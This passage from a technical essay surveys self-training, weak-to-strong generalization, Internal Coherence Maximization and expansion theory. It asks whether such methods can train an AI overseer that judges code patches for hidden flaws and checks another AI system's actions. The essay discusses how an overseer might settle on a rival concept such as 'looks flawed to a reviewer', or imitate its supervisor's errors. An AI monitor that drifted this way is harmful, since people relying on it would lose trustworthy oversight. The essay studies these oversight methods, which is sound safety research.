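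The labels on a set of training cases can be written as a sum of independent patterns, or directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue d, which is large if the penalty charges little for that pattern. Under a penalty on roughness, for example, broad trends have large eigenvalues and local exceptions have small ones. If the labels contain an amount z of a pattern, the learner fits the amount a that minimises

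(a − z)² + c·a²/d

where c is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = z·d/(c + d). The next copy starts from a instead of z, so the learner shrinks the pattern again. With a fixed penalty of c = 1, the learner keeps these shares of each pattern:

| Eigenvalue of the pattern | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 9% | under 0.1% |

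This can reverse a verdict. Suppose +1 means "flawed", −1 means "sound", and a reviewer has labelled one patch +1. The patch contains a length check, so a simple pattern with eigenvalue 10 contributes −0.75. A more complex pattern with eigenvalue 1 captures the flaw and contributes +1.75. After one round the prediction is −0.68 + 0.88 = +0.19, so the learner calls the patch flawed. After the second it is −0.62 + 0.44 = −0.18, and the learner calls the patch sound, because refitting has shrunk the complex pattern's contribution until it no longer outweighs the simple one's.

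The fixed penalty is a simplification. In the setting that Mobahi and colleagues analyse, c changes every round so that the learner reaches a chosen level of training error. The bounds they derive for c rise as the labels shrink, so the penalty tends to become stronger. Eventually the labels are so small that predicting zero everywhere achieves that error level, and nothing is left of the original function. They prove that the learner relies on fewer and fewer patterns before that point. If the lost patterns are noise, the first few rounds reduce overfitting and improve accuracy. Further rounds can remove patterns that matter, which Mobahi and colleagues also saw in experiments.

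The result doesn't apply directly to the patch overseer. A loop that turns every prediction into "flawed" or "sound" restores the labels to full size each round, which interrupts the shrinking. The textbook loop also keeps the seed labels in its training set, and they can preserve any exceptions they contain. But if an exception appears only among the unlabelled cases and the overseer mislabels it, the wrong label goes into the next round.

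A rule is "simple" here if the learner's penalty on it is small, which need not match what a person would call simple. For a pretrained model, the representation presumably has a large influence on which rules get a small penalty. If pretraining had produced a single feature close to "this code has a flaw", repeated fitting might favour the intended concept over a rule about length checks.

### Testing for new ability with pass@k

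If self-training only strengthens existing answers, it should make right answers more frequent without making many more problems solvable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and that training raises one to 50% while lowering the other to 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 25%. With 64 attempts, the original model has a 96% chance of solving each problem. The trained model is almost certain to solve one but has only a 6% chance of solving the other, so its average is 53%. Training has therefore improved the model when the number of attempts, k, is small and made it worse when k is large.

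Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found this crossover in a task where a computer can check every answer. A 4-billion-parameter model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and wrote a short program to perform it. An interpreter ran the program on further examples the model hadn't seen. Strozzi kept the model's correct programs, trained the next version on them, and repeated this once. No larger model supplied answers or judgements.

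Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, ran a similar test in chemistry. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a larger model's worked reasoning to predict the products of reactions. They then trained it on its own output in two stages, one using its correct predictions and the other using pairs of a correct and an incorrect prediction. They tested it on 5,000 reactions.

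| Test | Smaller k, before → after | Larger k, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Strozzi, easy programs | 46.0% → 53.0% (k = 8) | 68.0% → 61.5% (k = 64) |
| Strozzi, hard programs | 38.0% → 46.0% (k = 8) | 57.5% → 52.5% (k = 64) |
| Aneesh and colleagues, reactions | 28.7% → 41.6% (k = 1) | 63.8% → 67.9% (k = 9) |

Strozzi repeated the training from four random seeds, and the original model overtook the trained one at k = 64 every time, on both sets of tasks. On the easy tasks, pass@8 rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round but only 1.9 in the second. Strozzi tested only one model and one kind of task, and two rounds are too few to rule out later gains.

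In the chemistry study, accuracy on one attempt rose by 13 points, but the share of reactions solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only four points. The model almost never predicted the products of reactions that form ring structures called heterocycles, before or after self-training. A larger model with 27 billion parameters gained nothing measurable from self-training. It was already right in 85.8% of its samples on the training reactions, so it had little room to improve. Aneesh and colleagues trained each model only once, so the study doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

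Both studies checked the models' outputs against correct answers, which a loop on unjudgeable patches could not do. Even this feedback mostly made existing answers more frequent rather than adding new ability. But it also helped right answers overtake more common wrong ones, which majority voting doesn't reliably do. In the chemistry study, the most common of nine predictions was right for 46.1% of reactions before self-training and 54.0% after it, so the right answer had overtaken a wrong one on some reactions. A check against the recorded product rewards a right answer even when it is rare, whereas a majority vote rewards the most common answer.

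Studies of reinforcement learning with golden labels have produced mixed results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the original model could solve all 29 within 64 samples. *Ring-Zero* (2026) followed a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), tool-using agents could solve 251 of 300 problems after training, up from 243, but there was no net change on pure mathematics.

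The order of training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics but lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Training with golden labels therefore seems able to add new ability. A loop that depends on majority votes is poorly suited to adding it, because the model's most common answer is often wrong on problems at the edge of its competence.

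### What pass@k can and cannot show

When accuracy on one attempt rises and pass@k for large k stays flat or falls, sharpening is the natural explanation. The opposite finding, that a model solves a problem only after training, is weaker evidence of new ability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Requiring it to finish excludes problems on which it ran out of tokens. But a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Strozzi found that types of task with no successes in small samples often had some in larger ones.

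Allowing more attempts reduces this problem but creates another. A model that samples at random gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so nearly every problem would count as solvable with unlimited attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore treats pass@k as one practical measure of what a model can reach, not as the same thing. A fall in pass@k at large k is equally ambiguous, because a trained model may still be able to solve a problem but sample the solution too rarely for it to appear in 64 attempts.

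A more basic difficulty is that an overseer's verdicts have only two possible values, so one that flips a coin will include the right verdict among eight attempts 99.6% of the time. He and colleagues make the same point about multiple-choice questions. The pass@k results come from tasks where guessing rarely works, so they provide little direct evidence about yes-or-no judgements. A better test would be to ask the overseer for an input that makes the program misbehave, which would be hard to guess and easy to check.

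### Why sharpening is still useful

A correct answer that appears once in 64 samples is of little use unless something can pick it out. Strozzi used correct labels from the interpreter to train a second model to choose among the candidate programs that fitted the visible examples, and this raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 points. Where nobody can check the answers, making the right answer more common may be more useful than keeping it among many samples.

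Sharpening also saves computation. In the chemistry study, voting over nine samples before self-training gave 46.1% accuracy, and a single sample afterwards gave 41.6%. An overseer that has to check every action of another AI system may only have enough compute for one sample per action.

The same process works against the designers if the overseer already favours a rival concept. Suppose 75% of its sampled verdicts on disputed patches follow the rival concept "looks flawed to a reviewer", the same 3-to-1 leaning as in the earlier example. With β = 1, two rounds of majority rewards raise that share to 89% and then 96%.

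## The case that the concept is already there and only needs selecting

Proponents can accept that relabelling adds no evidence about which concept the designers meant, but argue that very little such evidence is necessary. To predict text well, a model has to learn what separates true statements from false ones and sound code from faulty code. On this view, labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the designers want.

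In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a supervisor only has to elicit what a model already knows. For example, a model that can write complicated programs should also know whether a program follows the user's instructions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) drop the labels, because they argue that pretrained models already represent mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. Collin Burns and Jan Leike worked on both papers, the first at OpenAI and the second at Anthropic.

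### How few labels selection needs

On this view, the representation, R, already contains the intended concept and leaves few serious alternatives to it. This is compatible with all of the information argument.

Suppose the representation contains 1,000 equally likely concepts. Picking one takes about 10 bits of information. A supervisor who labels correctly 75% of the time, with random errors, supplies at most 0.19 bits per label, so 53 labels could in principle be enough.

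Faulty labels can therefore select a concept that the model then applies more accurately than its supervisor does. Say a supervisor labels 1,000 patches and gets 750 right. A model that applies "has a flaw" perfectly agrees with the 750 correct labels, while a model that goes by the length of the patch might agree with 500. The first concept fits the labels better, and a model that settles on it is more accurate than its supervisor. But a model that predicts what this supervisor would say agrees with all 1,000, so the case depends on the model both favouring the intended concept and finding the supervisor's mistakes hard to imitate.

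### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly, so they put a small model in the place of the people:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on golden labels and had it label fresh cases. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
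3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on golden labels, to find the ceiling.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports results for a 14-billion-parameter student supervised by GPT-2. On science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, so the PGR is 13.2/28.7, or 46%. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the student recovered only one point of the 25-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 4%.

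Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when they were only a little larger than their supervisors. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. That is discouraging for overseer models, because reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to what they do.

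They then tried to make students rely less on the supervisor. Their confidence loss trains the student towards a mixture of two verdicts:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives a patch a 70% chance of being flawed and the student classifies it as sound, the target is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. Training then pushes the student towards "sound", against the supervisor's prediction. The second term is a form of self-training.

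With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt the performance of smaller students. It also hurt performance on the reading questions in Lang and colleagues' experiments, where the student trained with it scored 62.2%, below both its GPT-2 supervisor (64.9%) and a student trained without it (65.9%). This is what we would expect on the sharpening account, since reinforcing the student's predictions helps only if they already tend towards the intended concept.

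Burns and colleagues also tried passing labels along a chain of increasingly large models. On chess puzzles, adding two intermediate sizes increased the performance gap recovered (PGR), most of all for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the chain helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

### Whether students select a concept or imitate their supervisor

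A student could beat its supervisor without cleanly selecting the intended concept, so Burns and colleagues looked at what the students had learned. On cases the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did. This is surprising because all the students had trained on labels with such errors, and the larger ones had more capacity to fit them. In a few settings with the confidence loss, students agreed with the ground-truth labels more often than with the supervisor's.

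They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained on golden labels reached 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model and 78% on the model after it was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on golden labels gave 82%. Training on the faulty weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, which is good evidence for selection.

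But the students also imitated their supervisors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding that point requires golden labels.

Burns and colleagues name two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Their strong models had not been specially trained to predict the errors of small models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people say. The pretraining text also probably contained human answers to similar questions, which may be easier to elicit than knowledge that nobody has written down. They partly tested the second concern with images. When AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a newer model pretrained without class labels, the newer model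 still did much better than AlexNet.

A blog post also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) takes both worries further. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who can't predict the typos learns the corrected text, but a strong enough reader with enough pages will learn to predict the typos too. The post also argues that if selection works by moving the model towards the closest thing in its pretraining data, the best of that data roughly limits how well the model can do. It allows for some progress beyond this limit, since language models do give useful answers to questions nobody has asked before. The limit would be serious for the patch overseer, whose pretraining text presumably includes many good reviews of short patches but few of patches across hundreds of files.

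### Retraining the student on its own labels

Weak-to-strong training becomes label bootstrapping when the student relabels the cases and a new student trains on those labels. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, tried this on eight datasets covering mathematics, planning, science and several kinds of reasoning, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The second student got fewer answers right than the first. Combining the first student's labels with the weak supervisor's worked better than using the student's alone, but no better than using the supervisor's alone.

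This is hard to explain on the selection view. The first student was more accurate than its supervisor, so its labels were cleaner and should have identified the concept more clearly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the student's overconfidence and the lack of variety in its labels, though their comparisons don't isolate either cause. Another plausible reason is that a model doesn't readily learn a different supervisor's errors but easily reproduces its own, so a student can correct a weak supervisor in a way that it can't correct itself.

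Lang and colleagues got better results by using the student's labels selectively. They gave the student a second output that estimates the probability that it can answer a question correctly. When this exceeded 80%, they trained on the student's own label. Otherwise, they used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar cases. The table gives the PGR on three tasks.

| Supervisor and task | Weak labels only | With confidence loss | Selective |
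|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, commonsense reading | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Larger supervisor, science | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Larger supervisor, yes-or-no reading | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Larger supervisor, commonsense reading | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The method beat both alternatives throughout. But the student learned when its answers were reliable by comparing them with golden labels on a different dataset. These labels are an external signal in the sense of the information argument. Developers of the patch overseer could get such labels from short patches. Lang and colleagues report that the self-assessment transfers to other tasks and to harder questions, which is encouraging, though they could test this only on questions with known answers.

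### Weak labels as evidence about a hidden concept

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, turn the selection view into mathematics. They treat a strong model's answers as a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ α_k · p(y | x, k)

Here k indexes the concepts the model could be applying, and α_k is the model's prior weight on concept k. In their main example, the concepts are personas and the designers want the pirate persona. A weak model, asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, answers in pirate style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. Ideally, the strong model would learn only the style from this label.

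Fine-tuning on weak labels doesn't achieve that in their model. The student becomes a blend of the supervisor, including its errors, and the original strong model, which has not selected the right concept. Changing the proportions reduces one error but increases the other, so no blend removes both.

Their alternative is to put m weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt and have it answer each question afresh. Under their assumptions, the model then updates its weights by Bayes' rule:

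new weight on k ∝ α_k · p(y′₁ | x₁, k) · … · p(y′_m | x_m, k)

where y′ is a weak label. The strong model answers with its own knowledge, so the new labels keep the persona and lose most of the factual errors. The developers then fine-tune on n of these refined labels. Somerstep and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most a constant times

d·σ²/n + Σ (α_k / α_k*) · e^(−mρ)

The first term is ordinary estimation error, where d is the size of the input and σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers. The second sums over the rivals to the intended concept k*, and ρ measures how informative each weak example is. If the only rival starts with a 3-to-1 advantage and ρ is 0.1, the second term is 3 with no examples, 1.1 with ten and 0.02 with fifty. The designers therefore need only a few dozen more examples to overcome a strong initial leaning towards the rival.

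The theorem covers only concepts that differ on the examples. It assumes that the concepts are unrelated linear functions and that the weak labels come from the right concept, with added noise or bias. It therefore can't help choose between "has a flaw" and "looks flawed to a reviewer", which agree on every seed label.

One experiment separates the persona from the facts. GPT-4o-mini was the student, Llama-2-7B supplied the weak labels, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

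| Method | Factual content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Chain through GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The chain of models passed on both the persona and the errors. The substitute, which trained the student on its own answers as well as the weak ones, preserved the facts but lost most of the persona. In separate tests on mathematics, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 directly on weak labels often made it worse.

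Because of that last result, Somerstep and colleagues question how Burns and colleagues measure success. The PGR compares a student with its supervisor, so it can be positive even if the strong model would have done better with no weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues count weak-to-strong generalization as real only when the student beats the original strong model. This demand is fair, since Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full fine-tuning on many tasks.

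Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refined labels stay imperfect if the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from its prompt. If it mistakes the pirate for a sailor in one prompt out of ten, a tenth of the refined labels will follow the sailor, however many are produced. The earlier theorem implies that longer prompts should reduce this share. They also prove that an idealised procedure could converge on the right answers, but warn that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Other theorists give conditions under which training directly on weak labels does correct errors, and these conditions concern the unlabelled cases more than the choice of concept.

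### Internal Coherence Maximization

If the model already has the concept, a prompt might be enough to select it. Wen and colleagues tested this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that scores candidate sets of labels in two ways to find the set that is most coherent according to the model.

*Mutual predictability* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each case, the algorithm puts the other labelled cases into the prompt and records the log-probability of that case's label, then adds up the log-probabilities. The sum is high when one concept explains the whole set of labels.

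*Logical consistency* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, or judging both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. Without this check, the algorithm can get a high score by giving every case the same label, which happened almost every time on one dataset.

The total score is

U = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

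with α between 20 and 50. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The consistency rule leaves four possible labellings. Two of them are mixed, for instance with honesty and cheating both on the harmless side. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 40% in a mixed labelling, and 90% in the one that favours honesty and correct code. The mutual predictability is then 4 × ln 0.4 = −3.7 for the first and 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.4 for the second.

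The fourth labelling reverses every verdict, and it is also coherent if the question is what is more *harmful*. Only the word "harmless" in the statements, and the model's understanding of it, counts against this labelling. Coherence therefore rules out some labellings, but choosing among the rest depends on the prompt and the model's representation.

Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

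1. Give eight random cases random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a case, which may already have a label. Cases with a logical link to labelled ones get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two cases and keep the pair with the best score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it anyway with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and with the number of steps so far.
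6. Repeat from step 2, and finally fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Step 5 lets the search recover from early mistakes. With the published settings, the algorithm accepts a 5-point drop with 61% probability on the first step and 2% on the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and with 70 billion for the others. These are the accuracies on unseen cases, next to two alternatives:

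| Task | Golden or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The Alpaca comparison trained on ordinary human labels, one per case, and took its test answers from a majority vote of four people. ICM therefore predicted the panel's opinion better than training on single annotators' labels did, but this doesn't show that it judges helpfulness better than people can.

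Two checks support the idea that the concept came from the model. When Wen and colleagues made all eight starting labels wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately. When they replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, results got clearly worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model would have made the remaining errors anyway, so learning from them does little damage but doesn't correct them.

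If, as the first check suggests, eight wrong labels can't move the search away from the concept the model favours, eight right ones may also fail to do so when the model favours a concept other than the intended one. ICM can overwrite its starting labels, so a version that kept trusted seeds fixed might behave differently. Wen and colleagues accept that the method depends on how salient the concept is to the model, as its failure with the sun poems shows.

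*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four models. On everyday moral questions, it raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 67% to 96%. Gains were smallest on utilitarian comparisons, where the same model went from 49% to 60%. The correct answers in these tests are judgements that most annotators agreed on. A model that had selected "what most people would say" would score as well as one that had selected "what is right", so the results can't show which concept ICM found.

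### The assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. Thousands of long conversations don't fit into one prompt, so they changed the algorithm. They split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all parts but one, and had it relabel the part left out. They repeated this for every part over several rounds. This version closely resembles the textbook self-training loop.

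They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, with only the instruction to prefer the more helpful, harmless and honest one. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. On average the two assistants scored equally well. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Claude 4 Opus's production reward model graded both, so the scores measure agreement with another Anthropic model's preferences and are not an independent check of quality.

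ICM does less well when the reward models are tested directly. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels produced a more accurate reward model on average than ICM did with the same number of cases. On the two hardest test sets, most reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM on 5,000 cases beat 512 human labels by 6%. Wen and colleagues explain that the model's latent abilities limit any unsupervised method, and they expect the comparison with human labels to change once models are broadly superhuman.

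### Simple baselines and the value of more golden labels

Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success comes from its search and found that much simpler methods come close on the same datasets. On Alpaca, one example with a random label made the model almost as accurate as several examples with golden labels. A random label carries no information about helpfulness, so the model probably learned from the example only what kind of answer to give. Labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with correct ones. But fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched golden labels on both datasets.

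Part of ICM's apparent gain also came from a weak baseline. The original prompts ended in a stray space, which leads Llama models to predict a number next. Removing the space improved the model's performance before any training.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although Wen's team confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 cases. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65%. Other researchers told them they had similar trouble, though Alizadeh and colleagues report good results with the algorithm. ICM also needs a lot of computation, because every step runs the model again on every labelled case. Labelling 256 cases took hours on four high-end processors, while a simple bootstrapping method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

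None of this counts against the selection view, because if a random example and a consistency check elicit most of what golden labels do, the concept must already have been very easy to elicit. But it also means these datasets are easy tests, as Shrivastava and colleagues conclude.

On larger training sets, golden labels brought a ten-point gain, while self-generated labels mostly brought none. This is a harder problem for the view. Unstable training explains only part of the difference. When Shrivastava and colleagues generated the pseudo-labels once and kept them fixed, training no longer collapsed, but their bootstrapping methods still gained nothing from the extra data. They did not test ICM itself on training sets this large.

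If labels only had to point to a concept, their benefit should level off after a few hundred. Golden labels kept helping long after that, so they must do something more. On GSM8K, the prompt leaves little doubt about what "correct" means, so the model more likely learned from the extra labels to spot errors it had been missing, which would be a gain in sense 3, a new ability. On Alpaca, the labels may instead have conveyed the annotators' standards, such as how much helpfulness to give up for safety. This is evidence about the intended concept, which relabelling cannot supply, by the information argument. The model may still have had the knowledge all along and needed a large number of correct labels to bring it out. In each case, the real labels provided something that the model's own labels did not.

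### Whether the gender task shows superhuman judgement

The gender task is the best evidence that a model without human labels can outperform people. Each case is a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task is to identify the man's post. ICM was right about 80% of the time, while five freelance annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs.

With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points either way, but the gap would still be clear. However, the people labelling the pairs were experienced readers and writers with no particular training in the task. Only 53.8% of their labels were right on the 48 pairs that Wen and colleagues used as examples, so it is unsurprising that a model prompted with them did poorly. People who had practised with feedback might do much better.

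ICM also contributed little to the model's advantage. With their corrected prompts, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by just querying the pretrained model, and about 78% with many golden examples. The model had evidently learned the statistical differences between men's and women's blogs in pretraining, and it outperformed the annotators before any elicitation.

The task shows that human accuracy need not be a ceiling when the prompt names a concept that the model already applies better than people do, which is a success for the selection view in sense 1. It doesn't test sense 2, because "written by a man" leaves little room for a rival concept. Wen and colleagues could score the verdicts only because the bloggers had stated their gender, which gave a record of the truth independent of anyone's judgement. Developers have no such record for a long patch with a hidden flaw when they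 need the overseer's verdict.

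## The case that unlabelled cases correct and extend the seed labels

In the information argument, the unlabelled cases, U, are a separate input. Several groups of theorists have explained how this input can make a model more accurate than the labels it learned from. Most of their results rely on cases resembling one another. A model that has to treat similar cases alike cannot reproduce a few wrong labels surrounded by right ones.

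Suppose the long patches fall into clusters of ten, and all ten patches in a cluster share the same true label. A labeller, the teacher, is right on 80% of them. A student model learns from the teacher's labels but has to give every patch in a cluster the same verdict, so it adopts the majority label and flips a coin if there is a tie. Its accuracy depends on where the teacher's errors fall:

| Where the teacher is wrong | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
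|---|---|---|
| Two patches in every cluster | 80% | 100% |
| Each patch independently, with a 20% chance | 80% | about 98% |
| One whole cluster in five | 80% | 80% |
| Six patches in every third cluster | 80% | 67% |

In the last row the student does worse than its teacher, because in every third cluster it replaces four correct labels with wrong ones. The student is given no true labels in any of the four cases. Besides the teacher's labels, it has the clusters and the rule that each cluster has one label, much as Yarowsky's loop had the rule that a word keeps one meaning throughout a document.

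### Expansion

Real cases rarely come in sealed clusters. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, use overlapping neighbourhoods instead. They start from the slightly altered versions of a case, such as an image with small changes to its pixels, and call two cases neighbours if their altered versions overlap. Their central assumption is *expansion*, which means that any small set of cases from one class has a neighbourhood several times its own size. If P(V) is the share of the class that a set V makes up, and N(V) is the set of all its neighbours, a class has (a, c)-expansion when

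P(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P(V), 1} for every V with P(V) ≤ a

They also assume *separation*, meaning that at most a small share μ of cases have an altered version with a different true label.

The student's training objective penalises it for disagreeing with the teacher and for giving a case and its altered versions different verdicts. If the student repeats the teacher's mistakes on some cases, it will also be wrong on their neighbours, because it treats neighbours alike. The teacher labelled most of those neighbours correctly, so repeating the mistakes causes more disagreement with the teacher than correcting them does. In a cluster of ten cases with two wrong labels, a student that gives every case the wrong verdict disagrees with eight labels, and one that gives every case the right verdict disagrees with two.

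Wei and colleagues prove that if the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class, and c is above 3, then

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of each class, then with c = 5 and μ = 0 the student's error is at most 10%. In one idealised case, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, sets of up to 16% of a class expand by a factor of 6. The student's error is then at most 40% of its teacher's, plus the μ term.

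Separation is harder to satisfy for code than for photographs. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a few pixels are altered, but changing one character can introduce a flaw into a patch. With c = 5 and μ = 5%, the second term of the bound adds 12.5 points. The total of 22.5% is above the teacher's own error rate, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. The designers could define neighbours more narrowly, for instance as patches that differ only in variable names. That would reduce μ, but it would also shrink the neighbourhoods and so reduce c.

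The clusters of ten don't have expansion in this strict sense, because a whole cluster is a small set with no neighbours outside itself. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues use a weaker condition that concerns only the teacher's mistakes. Every set of mislabelled cases larger than some share q must have more correctly labelled neighbours than it has members. For a student that never separates neighbours and fits the teacher's labels well enough, the bound becomes

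student's error ≤ 2q + disagreement with teacher − teacher's error

When the teacher gets two patches wrong in every cluster, q is 0 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 20% of patches, so the bound is 0 + 20 − 20 = 0%. When the teacher gets every patch wrong in one cluster out of five, the mislabelled patches have no correct neighbours, so q is 20%. The student agrees with the teacher on every patch, and the bound is 40 + 0 − 20 = 20%. Both results match the table.

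Wei and colleagues also prove that, if larger sets expand too, a student can find the classes without a teacher by treating neighbours alike and assigning enough cases to each class. But it cannot tell which class is which. The patch overseer, for example, could separate flawed patches from sound ones without identifying which group was flawed. This agrees with the information argument, because unlabelled cases can supply the dividing line but identifying the class on each side still requires a label.

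Expansion is hard to observe in a training set because real examples are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used an image generator. They took generated images that a classifier got wrong and searched the generator's whole range of outputs for similar images that the classifier got right. Some were much closer than any in a training set of 100,000 generated images. This supports the expansion assumption for images, but nobody has shown that long patches have the same structure.

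### Pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can surpass its teacher. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student is more accurate than the teacher on the cases the teacher labelled. In *coverage expansion*, the student does well on cases the teacher left unlabelled. The textbook loop needs both, because its confidence threshold leaves many cases unlabelled in the early rounds.

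The theory does not rely on the common assumption that labelling errors are random noise. A weaker model's errors depend on the input, so it will make the same mistake every time it is given the same case. A powerful enough student could learn those mistakes exactly, and the theory has to explain why it doesn't.

Their explanation also uses expansion, this time between two particular groups. For the cases of one class, let α be the teacher's error rate. The number c measures how well sets of correctly labelled cases connect to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, for example, then a set containing half of the correctly labelled cases has more than 40% of the mislabelled cases as neighbours. For a student that always gives neighbours the same verdict, the bound is

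student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + α · (1 − 3c/2)

Another term accounts for students that sometimes separate neighbours. If the groups are not connected, c is 0 and the bound is the teacher's error plus the student's disagreement with the teacher. If c is above 2/3, the last term is negative and the bound is lower than that disagreement.

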